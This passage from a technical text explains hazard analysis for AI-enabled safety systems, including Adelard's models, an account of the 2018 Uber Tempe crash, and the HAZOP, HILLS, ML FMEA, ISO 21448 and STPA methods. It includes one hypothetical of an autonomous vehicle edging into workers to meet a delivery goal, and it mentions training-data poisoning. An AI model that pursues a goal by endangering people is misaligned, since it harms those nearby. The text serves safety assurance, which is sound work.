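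In an *information-flow model*, the analyst follows a piece of data and records what it means at each step. Suppose the detector gives a worker's distance from the camera, but the braking software treats it as the distance from the front bumper, which is 1 m ahead of the camera. The architecture diagram would show a sound connection, since the number arrives on time and in the right format. Adelard asks analysts to look for mismatches of interpretation like this one as well as technical mismatches. The operator might also misinterpret the detector's output, taking "no person" to mean that it has confirmed the path is clear, when it means only that the detector has not recognised anyone.

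A *control-structure model* is the diagram of commands and feedback that analysts draw in STPA. For the example site, the diagram shows the vehicle below the manager who sets the speed, and it shows that the manager gets no feedback about *D*.

*Task analysis* covers the operator's time and effort, which the control structure leaves out. The control diagram has an arrow labelled "release" from the operator to the vehicle. To release a vehicle, the operator has to notice that it has stopped, find its video, look for people and press a button. If this takes 20 seconds per vehicle and three vehicles stop together, the last one waits 40 seconds before the operator looks at it. An operator under pressure to keep containers moving may start skipping the search for people.

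*Role analysis* covers duties that a task analysis may miss because nobody performs them. For example, when the site issues new jackets, the purchasing officer may assume that the vehicle team will test the detector on them, while the vehicle team does not know that the jackets have changed. A task analysis would show no error, since both did everything they had agreed to do.

A *supply-chain model* includes companies whose staff never visit the site. The camera's manufacturer might switch to a cheaper lens under the same part number, so that the images no longer resemble the training data. Two components from different vendors might also contain the same pretrained model and share its errors, even though an architecture diagram based on vendor names would show them as independent.

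Any of these models can end up describing an idealised site. For example, the official procedure may require staff to search the video before every release, while the night shift releases vehicles after a glance. Adelard wants the analysis to cover the system as people actually use it, so the analyst has to watch the work as well as read the procedures.

### How much the AI component may do

The analyst also needs to record how much the AI component can do without a person's agreement. Adelard proposes four levels of autonomy, and the table gives the vehicle's detector a different role at each one.

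| Level | What the AI does | Role of the detector | What this means for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts and leaves their interpretation to people | Counts the people at each crossing for a weekly report | Other records can expose a wrong count, but omissions and bias are harder to notice |
| Advice | Suggests an action that a person must accept | Marks a person on the operator's screen and suggests stopping | The analyst must also judge when the operator will follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
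| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a fixed range | Applies the brakes | The analyst may be able to list every kind of wrong output, but not the conditions that produce them |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions that affect several systems | Forms part of a system that chooses routes, speeds and when to pass people | The analyst cannot list every sequence of actions or decide which are safe |

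The detector in the running example has limited control, so it can be wrong in only four ways. Adelard warns that even at this level of control, a learned component can introduce new behaviour, because small amounts of noise in the input may make the output oscillate. The vehicle might then brake, release and brake again in front of a stationary worker.

At full autonomy, the requirements usually become goals to reach and states to avoid. A vehicle that had to "deliver the containers by noon without hitting anyone" might edge into a group of workers until they moved, which the wording allows even though nobody intended it. If the analyst can't tell in advance whether a plan is safe, a monitor can only react once the system is in an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses with no safety significance, or to places where something external bounds the behaviour,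 such as an enclosed area for a robot. It recommends developing assurance methods for the other levels first.

Adelard says that the difficulties of a lower autonomy level normally apply at higher levels too. This is true of many human problems, such as misplaced trust, but a lower-level system can still be more difficult in other ways. A tool that writes summaries of plant data controls nothing but can be wrong in countless ways, whereas a detector that can only apply the brakes has very few possible outputs. The system description should therefore include the range of outputs alongside the autonomy level.

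Some systems also don't fit a single level. A test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 planned its own manoeuvres, which made it fully autonomous in Adelard's sense. That level implies limited human oversight, but the car's developer relied on a person in the driving seat to watch it continuously.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, which worked only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.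 The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s).

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The driving system never classified her as a pedestrian. Most of the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
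|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
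| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Two design rules made the changing labels so harmful. First, the software predicted an object's movement partly from a goal that it assigned to each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Second, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed, so with each new label it lost the record of the woman's movement across the road.

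The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. A reviewer could have read and questioned these rules, unlike the weights of a trained model.

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in emergencies, because Uber was concerned that false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

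After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a rate of change of deceleration of 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

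A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second suppression alone would have changed little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph when the emergency began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the second limit spreads the build-up to full braking over 1.4 seconds. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These figures, which ignore any delay in the brakes, suggest that an analyst would have had to examine the suppression, both braking limits and the path prediction together.

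The Volvo had its own collision-warning and automatic braking system, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but NTSB concluded more broadly that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that the two systems could run together.

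### The operator, the company and the state

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. Investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view of the woman from the moment the radar detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

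Uber had made such a failure more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, arguing that a new tablet had made the recording simpler. This also let it run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do overall, despite having less to do on the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone.

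Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of this operator, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. The unit testing the cars had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them all to a poor safety culture.

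Two other contributing factors lay outside the company. The woman had crossed in front of an approaching car, and tests found a level of methamphetamine that could have impaired her judgment. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or explain their safety measures before testing a car with a person inside. The next table sorts the contributing factors by the system boundary an analyst would have needed to draw to include them.

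| Contribution to the accident | Inside a technology-only boundary? |
|---|---|
| The software discarded earlier positions when a label changed | Yes |
| The software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Yes, but knowing that it mattered required knowledge of the streets |
| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact | Yes |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Only if the boundary enclosed the whole car |
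| The operator looked at her phone | No |
| Uber replaced two operators with one | No |
| Uber rarely reviewed the recordings | No |
| Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan | No |
| Arizona did not review test plans | No |
| The woman crossed in front of the car, possibly impaired | No |

A technology-only analysis would have listed the operator as the safeguard for any emergency beyond the braking limits. This would have looked reasonable, because she had the training and the view to act in time, but it would have given the analyst no reason to ask how often operators watched the road.

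Uber's simulation of the crash with its September 2018 software favours the narrow boundary. This software no longer discarded earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Better software alone might therefore have saved her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, knowing exactly which case the software had to handle. Before the crash, the company expected its system to meet cases it could not handle, which is why it put an operator in the car.

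A wide boundary would have brought together facts that people in different parts of the company already knew. Uber's training course taught operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. An information-flow model that included both the training staff and the software developers could have shown whether anyone had told the developers who wrote the prediction rules about these pedestrians. Even so, a wide boundary would not have guaranteed a better outcome, since an analyst can include a company's staffing decisions and still judge them acceptable.

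## Finding hazards with guidewords and known AI failure patterns

Once a team has models of the system, it can go through them and ask what could go wrong at each point. Adelard proposes using guidewords for this, as in a HAZOP. For detailed models, such as the flow of data from camera to brakes, it suggests the usual words, including "more", "less" and "other". For broader models, the team uses known AI pathologies as prompts and judges how likely each one is in this system. On the container site, for instance, the team might ask whether the remote operator could come to trust the detector too much.

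### A guideword study without a complete specification

The detector's designers never wrote down the right output for every image, but a HAZOP team can state the intended output in terms of the site instead of pixels. It might write, "When a person is in the vehicle's path and less than 10 m away, the detector reports 'person ahead' within 0.2 seconds." The team can apply the guidewords "no" or "late" to that sentence without knowing how the model recognises people.

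Borderline cases remain, such as the driver of a parked forklift. The team has to ask whoever writes the labelling instructions how to label each one, then check whether the existing labels match the answer. The study therefore produces new requirements as well as a list of hazards.

Causes are harder to find than deviations because nobody can read them from the detector's weights. The team has to work from the training data, the test results and the pathologies that similar models have shown. Adelard suggests consulting the literature on similar systems during scoping to check that the analysis covers the relevant pathologies.

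### Cause, pathology and symptom

Adelard distinguishes an unwanted AI behaviour, such as hallucination or systematic bias, from its cause and its symptoms. It calls the behaviour a *pathology*. The *cause* is a problem in the data, algorithm or software that a gap in development or assurance let through. A *symptom* is something a person or another device can observe in the output or on the user interface.

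In the orange vest example, the cause is that nearly every training image of a person includes a vest, and the pathology is that the detector relies on the vests. If a worker crosses in a grey jacket and the detector outputs "no person", there is no symptom, because the output is the same for an empty path.

Adelard warns that a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to tell from a right one. If a language model summarising plant data invents a temperature of 4,000 °C, the reader will probably notice, but the reader can detect an invented temperature within the normal range only by checking it against the instrument.

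Symptoms can also appear elsewhere in the system. If the scanner stops the vehicle for something the detector did not report, the detector may have missed something it should have reported. But the scanner also stops for pallets, so someone has to look at the image to tell, and a busy operator might not.

The pathologies depend on the type of model. Adelard notes that a classifier does not hallucinate but can be systematically biased because it uses the wrong features, so a checklist written for chatbots would suit the detector poorly. The categories also overlap a little. Adelard lists data drift as a pathology, although a change in what the workers wear seems more like a cause of missed people. The overlap matters little if the team records the cause, the pathology and the symptom, because each needs its own response. New training images address the cause, a test with grey jackets checks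 for the pathology, and a log of disagreements with the scanner may show the symptom.

### The output "person ahead"

The next table applies five guidewords to the detector's output. The entries are invented, and a real team would list several causes for each deviation.

| Guideword | Possible cause in the data | Effect on the vehicle | Symptom | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No: the detector does not report a person who is there | No training image shows a hooded rain cape | It drives on until the scanner stops it | None in the detector's output | The scanner |
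| Late: the report comes too late | Labellers skipped distant people | It starts braking too close to the person | Harder braking than usual in the log | The scanner, and a lower speed near crossings |
| Intermittent: the report comes and goes | Few images show people partly hidden by railings | It brakes, releases and brakes again | Reports that flicker from frame to frame | Software that holds the stop until the path has been clear for 2 seconds |
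| Wrong place: the person seems farther away | Nearly all the distance labels belong to standing adults, so a crouching worker looks distant | It starts braking too close to the person | A distance that differs from the scanner's | A comparison of the two distances, with braking for the shorter one |
| False alarm: the detector reports a person who isn't there | Labellers marked life-size posters as people | It stops for nobody | A stop with an empty path on the video | None needed for the stop itself, because standing still is the safe state |

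An intermittent report is a mix of detections and misses, so it adds no new kind of error for a single image. It has its own row because the vehicle reacts differently to a flickering report than to a steady miss. In a related problem, the test car's software in Tempe lost the pedestrian's track each time it changed her label.

A missed detection is the most dangerous deviation and the hardest to observe, because it leaves no trace unless another device contradicts the detector. False alarms visibly stop the vehicle, so a site that relied only on complaints would hear mostly about them and might ask the supplier to make the detector less sensitive.

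Most of the safeguards work whatever caused the deviation. The scanner stops the vehicle for a worker the detector missed, whether the cause was a rain cape or something nobody has thought of. This is the main reason a guideword study remains useful without a complete specification. The team can work out the effects and safeguards from the few possible outputs, even if its list of causes is incomplete. It can't work out how often each deviation will occur, because that depends on the causes. The scanner appears in several rows, so the team needs to study it as carefully as the detector and look for conditions that affect both.

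### HILLS

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues try to extend guidewords to the places where such causes arise. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and applies guidewords at each. They illustrate it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. A camera sends images to an object detector, and the vehicle plans its path from the detector's output.

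At the *system level*, HILLS is close to an ordinary HAZOP. When Qi and colleagues applied "no action" to the flow of data from the camera, they found the hazard "erratic trajectory", because a vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current. A temporary loss of camera data could cause the hazard, and an acoustic guidance system could compensate.

The *ML-lifecycle level* covers work done before the vehicle enters the water, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing the training settings. A mistake here cannot injure anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call it a latent hazard. At the *inner-ML level*, the analyst examines the model layer by layer if it has five layers or fewer, and in larger blocks if it has more.

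Some old guidewords needed new meanings. "Less", for instance, now refers to an amount of data instead of water. Qi and colleagues also introduced five new guidewords for the two lower levels. The table gives their meanings, with invented examples from the container site.

| New guideword | Meaning in HILLS | Example on the container site |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong | A labeller marks a worker as a pallet |
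| Invalid | A data value or flow is invalid and may conflict with other components | The camera's timestamps do not match the scanner's |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete | A label gives a person's position but no distance |
| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data | Someone adds doctored images to the training set |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | A night image is too dark to show whether a person is there |

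The system-level analysis could identify misclassification as a cause of a crash, but not what caused the misclassification. At the lifecycle level, Qi and colleagues traced it to labelling mistakes and incomplete data. They also found threats that had been missed at the system level, such as an attacker poisoning the training data. They suggest a safeguard for each of these problems, such as checking the labels or tracing where the data came from.

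The inner-ML level is less convincing. Its entries attribute wrong outputs to features such as too few layers or an unsuitable filter size. Developers can vary these settings and see whether the average score improves, but an improvement does not show that a setting caused a particular missed dock. Adelard's 2026 report says that ascribing a failure to a specific part of a model is often very difficult or meaningless, although one of the HILLS authors worked at Adelard. HILLS does allow the analyst to stop before this level if safeguards at the higher levels deal with every hazard, and a site owner who bought a finished detector would have little choice but to stop there.

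A single case is weak evidence for the method. Its inventors did the analysis themselves and limited it to perception, although the project's vehicle also used learning to control its movements. They did not compare their results with those of a separate team using ordinary guidewords. Part of the gain may have come from widening the scope of the analysis, because a conventional team that included the labellers could have found "wrong label" with the old guideword "other than". "Incapable" seems more original, since it directs analysts to images that no labeller can classify.

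Qi and colleagues also propose linking the levels by looking for the same guideword at each. For example, "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. They concede that this works only if the experts choose identical words. As an alternative, they propose a network of conditional probabilities, but the probabilities in their example are only illustrative.

Adding levels and guidewords also makes the analysis take longer. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations, and of questionable results when they have too many or too few guidewords. Qi and colleagues list 11 parts to examine. If a team applied eight guidewords to three attributes of each part, it would have 264 deviations to discuss, which would take 44 hours at ten minutes each.

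### Failure mode and effects analysis for machine learning

FMEA normally starts from the ways a component can fail, but nobody can list the ways a trained model can fail internally. One solution is to start from the model's wrong outputs instead. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) ranks misread traffic signs by the danger they create. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 could make a car speed dangerously. An ordinary accuracy score would count that mistake the same as reading 120 as 60, which usually only slows the car down.

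*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies a similar analysis to a pedestrian detector, listing classes of error with their underlying causes and countermeasures. It recommends also working backward from failures found during validation to their causes. This is especially useful for a learned component because it can reveal causes that nobody would have listed.

Another solution is to analyse the process that produces the model. Schmitt and Seifert, who work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, did this with several colleagues in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). They took a form of FMEA that manufacturers use for production lines and applied it to eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. Their template combines each step with guidewords such as "missing", "incorrect"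 and "too little", and lists possible safeguards.

For example, if data collection is late, developers may train the model on images from the wrong season. On the container site, a detector trained on summer images might have no examples of people in winter coats. The template recommends specifying the season, time of day and weather when requesting the data. Other entries are weaker. For a poor choice of input features, the template recommends recording how the developers transformed the data, which helps someone trace the mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

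The team then rates every failure for severity *S*, occurrence *O* and difficulty of detection *D*, and multiplies the ratings to get a *risk priority number*:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

*Utilizing process mining in quality management* gives an example from a radiotherapy clinic that was introducing AI software to outline organs on scans.

| Failure mode | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
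| Incorrect outline of an organ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Misinterpretation of an image artefact | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Software integration error | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| No validation for specific disease sites | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Three quite different problems receive the same number. The last row has the lowest priority, but the clinic needs validation data to know how often the software draws wrong outlines. If nobody has validated the software for a disease site, the 3 for occurrence in the first row is a guess. The vehicle's detector would present the same problem, because the occurrence rating for "no person" depends on the miss rate, which is hard to establish by testing.

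In *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the method's developers introduce criteria for severity, occurrence and detection tailored to machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. They also add a step for constructing the correct answers used in training, and a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards at system level. Without Step Zero, a team could carry out all eleven original steps well and still produce a detector unsuited to the site.

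In 2025, the developers listed a proof of concept as future work. A year later, they called the method proven and illustrated it with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. These applications suggest that engineers can use the method on real projects. Showing that it finds hazards other methods miss would require a comparison, preferably by people who did not develop it.

### Hazards without a failure

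Guidewords and failure modes both focus on departures from the designers' intent, so they can miss hazards in which no device has failed, such as the worker stepping out from behind a container. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

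The standard covers hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies*. According to ISO, these can be insufficiencies of specification, where the stated function is inadequate, or of performance, where a part cannot perform well enough for the function. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes the insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour. One example cause ISO gives is the inability to perceive the environment correctly, and it describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

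*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a case similar to the worker behind the container. An automated car approaches an area hidden from its sensors. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. If learned models handle perception and decisions, the analysis leads to a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas. The model could then learn to recognise places where an unseen pedestrian might be.

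On the container site, a speed limit might be simpler. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the vehicle by 3 m/s every second. At 3 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.9 m before the brakes act and another 1.5 m before it stops, so it would hit a worker who stepped out 1.5 m ahead and stood still. At 1.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.8 m in total. The standard's measures include functional restrictions like this one, as well as changes to the system itself.

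The team needs to estimate the risk to decide whether the restriction is worth the delay. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, propose questions about what they call the "foreseeable misbehaviour" of AI, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps missing the same piece of carpet. They ask how severe the consequences are, how often people use the system, how often the trigger occurs, how often it creates a hazard, and whether anyone can detect and limit the hazard. If one of every 5,000 encounters on the site involved a worker stepping out too close, the trigger would occur four times a year. The team would then have to judge how often the worker could jump clear.

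*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the separation between insufficiencies and faults because engineers have to keep two sets of analyses consistent. It also finds the standard vague on how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for one component. The detector illustrates both points. When it misses a person, it has failed by the definition used here, because the requirement was to brake for people, but under ISO 21448 the same miss can count as a performance insufficiency. To derive an acceptable miss rate from an acceptable number of injuries a year, engineers must first estimate how often the scanner will stop the vehicle when the detector misses someone.

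### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples in the table come from the invented site.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A worker in an orange vest crosses well ahead of the vehicle in daylight |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A worker steps out from behind a container |
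| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A worker carries a large panel, before anyone has noticed that the detector misses such people |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A flock of gulls lands in the path, which nobody has considered but which the vehicle handles safely |

Nobody can give a current example from Area 3, because naming a scenario makes it known. Developers reduce Area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use, and Area 3 by searching for scenarios they have missed. ISO's 2021 draft already included separate evaluations of the two areas. A system that handles every scenario in Area 2 safely can still be dangerous because of the scenarios that remain in Area 3.

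Some of the search can be automated. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to write scene descriptions, which a simulator then runs with the software that steers an autonomous system. A function *g* is negative when the system violates a safety constraint. If *g* is negative at any moment during a run, the program flags the scene as an Area 3 scenario. Otherwise, the scene counts as known and safe.

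The second label should be treated with some caution, because a safe run in a simulator is weak evidence about the real site. The method describes scenes as layouts on a grid, which suits obstructions, clutter and narrow passages. But a search that varied only the layout would not reveal that the detector depends on orange vests, because the layout doesn't include the colour of clothing.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a technique in which testers deliberately insert errors into the output of the perception system and watch what the vehicle does. They don't need to find the triggering condition first. On the container site, they could suppress the report "person ahead" for two seconds while a dummy stands in the path, and check that the scanner stops the vehicle. The result applies to every miss of that length that leaves the scanner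 unaffected, whether a rain cape or an unknown pattern caused it. The test does not show how often such misses occur.

### Judging completeness

A team can show that it applied every guideword to every data flow in its models. A reviewer can easily check this coverage, but it measures only how thoroughly the team worked through its own list.

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* reports a case study of an automated radiotherapy planning tool that experts had already analysed. Language models generated 79 failure modes that the earlier analyses had not identified. Three of them scored above the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear roles or accountability. The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, but the study cannot show how many failure modes are still missing.

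*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a review of such analyses, found that the most consistent weaknesses were where people and computers interact under time pressure. A team made up only of machine-learning specialists could easily miss these weaknesses, which suggests that the team should include people with other expertise.

The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting those caught both times. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

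*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46 different hazards, so about four remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Hazards that are hard for everyone to find violate the second assumption and make the estimate too low. Two teams using the same guidewords would probably miss the same hazards.

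Operating experience can also put an upper bound on how often undiscovered hazards occur. If the vehicle completes 3,000 representative encounters and no new kind of hazard appears, the rule used earlier for miss rates gives 95 per cent confidence that all the undiscovered kinds together occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. But this bound depends on somebody recognising a new hazard when it appears, and a miss without a symptom would look like a normal encounter.

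Adelard wants teams to apply a metric or criterion for how well they have covered AI pathologies and the system as people use it, but does not prescribe one. Prescribing one would be hard now because there is no agreed list to measure coverage against. Adelard names a broad base of AI pathologies and related guidewords as a topic for future research, and expects more pathologies to emerge as use of the technology spreads. For now, each team has to compile its own list, and a reviewer needs to know which sources the team used and when it last checked them.

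## Finding hazards in the control structure

STPA is a method built on a diagram of a system's commands and feedback. The analyst starts from the harm that the system must not cause, works out which commands could lead to it, and only then asks why a person or a program would give those commands. A guideword team instead starts from what a design should do and looks for departures from it.

### From losses to constraints

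The analyst first lists *losses*, meaning outcomes that someone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For the driverless vehicle, these might be injury to a person and damage to vehicles or cargo.

Next come the hazards that could lead to these losses. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method to AI that learns by trial and error, and they take three tests for a hazard from the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). A hazard has to be a state of the system, so a dirty lens and a dark night don't qualify. It has to lead to a loss in some worst case. It also has to be a state that the system never needs to be in, which rules out "the vehicle is moving". On the invented site, these states pass:

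- H1: The vehicle is moving towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance.
- H2: The vehicle is slowing too sharply for a vehicle behind to avoid it.
- H3: The vehicle is standing across an emergency exit.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the vehicle must never move towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance".

The second step is to draw the control structure. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something else. It has a *control algorithm* for choosing commands and a *process model*, which is its picture of the thing it controls. The vehicle's braking software is a controller. Its algorithm is to brake when a person is in the path, and its process model is whatever the detector last reported. The remote operator, who can stop or release the vehicle, is above the software in the diagram, and the site manager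 is above the operator.

In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. A complete entry names the controller, the command, what is wrong with it, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because whether the software's braking is safe depends on what is around the vehicle.

Finally, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The algorithm or the process model may be wrong, or the feedback may be missing or late. Each scenario leads to a more detailed constraint that engineers can implement and test.

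This order of work suits a learned component because the analyst doesn't need a list of the ways it can fail. If the software doesn't brake for a worker 2 m ahead, that is unsafe whatever happened inside the detector. But the analyst does need to know when a command is unsafe. For the vehicle, the analyst can calculate this from the stopping distance, which is 2.4 m from 3 m/s with the brakes assumed earlier. The sepsis warning studied in *From Silos to Systems* has no such formula, and whether a warning comes too late depends on how quickly an infection develops in a premature baby. For the image generators in the same study, people disagree about which pictures are harmful.

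### The "brake" command

STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the braking software, with invented details.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't brake for a worker who is pushing a tall trolley across the path | H1 | The detector doesn't report the worker |
| Given when unsafe | The software brakes hard for nobody while a forklift follows 2 m behind | H2 | The detector takes a poster for a person |
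| Wrong timing | The software brakes when a worker is already less than 2.4 m ahead | H1 | The software waits for several images to agree |
| Wrong duration | The software releases the brakes while a worker is still in the path | H1 | The worker bends down and the detector loses them |

The second row corrects an entry in the earlier guideword table, which treated a false alarm as harmless because standing still is the safe state. If the forklift behind is also travelling at 3 m/s and its driver takes a second to react, it covers 3 m before it begins to slow, so a gap of 2 m is too short even if its brakes are equally good. A HAZOP team could have noticed this, but STPA requires the analyst to write down the context for every command, which draws attention to what is behind the vehicle.

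A designer might respond by making the software wait until several images agree. This prevents some false alarms, but a half-second wait uses up 1.5 m. The detector then has to find the worker at least 3.9 m away, and if it first finds the worker at 3 m, the result is the case in the third row. Uber's engineers faced the same conflict when they suppressed emergency braking for one second in the Tempe test car.

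The fourth row covers braking that ends too soon and braking that lasts too long. After half a second of braking, the vehicle is still moving at 1.5 m/s, so it is dangerous if the software stops detecting the worker then. If the software mistakes a poster beside an emergency exit for a person and holds the brakes indefinitely, it creates H3. A timer that released the brakes after a minute would remove H3 but bring back H1 whenever the software had detected a real person. A designer who works through all four types together can see such conflicts before one safeguard undoes another.

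### From a missed worker to the labelling rules

In the first row, the braking software follows its algorithm correctly, but its process model is wrong because the software treats the output "no person" as proof that the path is empty. The detector gave that output because the trolley hid everything except the worker's legs.

The analyst can trace the model's failure to detect a partly hidden person back to its development. The supplier told labellers to mark a person only if at least half of the body was visible, so the model learned to ignore a pair of legs behind a trolley. A better labelling rule alone would have added few examples of people behind trolleys, because the supplier recorded its images during the day and the site moves most of its trolleys at night.

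The development process also has a control structure. The supplier's data manager controls the labellers through written instructions, and the labellers' questions are the feedback. If the labellers have no way to ask about partly hidden people, the manager never learns that the rule is causing trouble. The night supervisor knows about the trolleys but has no contact with the supplier. *From Silos to Systems* reports that missing feedback of this kind was a common problem across its case studies, because model developers often use data that another group collected at another time.

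| Link in the chain | What went wrong | Constraint | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking software | It treats "no person" as proof of a clear path | It must not speed up at a crossing unless the scanner also reports a clear path | The vehicle's designers |
| Labelling | The rule leaves out people who are mostly hidden | Labellers must mark any visible part of a person | The supplier |
| Data collection | The images show only the day shift | The images must cover every shift and the equipment in use | The supplier and the site owner |
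| Feedback from the site | Nobody tells the supplier about trolleys | The site must report new equipment before staff use it near the route | The site owner |

A reviewer can check all four constraints without understanding the detector's weights. The laser scanner should still stop the vehicle for the trolley, so the analyst must also examine the scanner's brake command using the same four types.

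The trace remains a hypothesis until the supplier tests it by relabelling the images, retraining the model and staging the same crossings again. If the misses continue, the labelling rule was not the main cause.

Some evidence supports giving the path into the model this much attention. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of adverse events that users and manufacturers reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. In more than 80 per cent of the events involving devices with machine learning, the device captured wrong data or none. This share may overstate the problem, since a blank reading is easier to notice and report than a plausible but wrong prediction.

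### Advice that becomes a command

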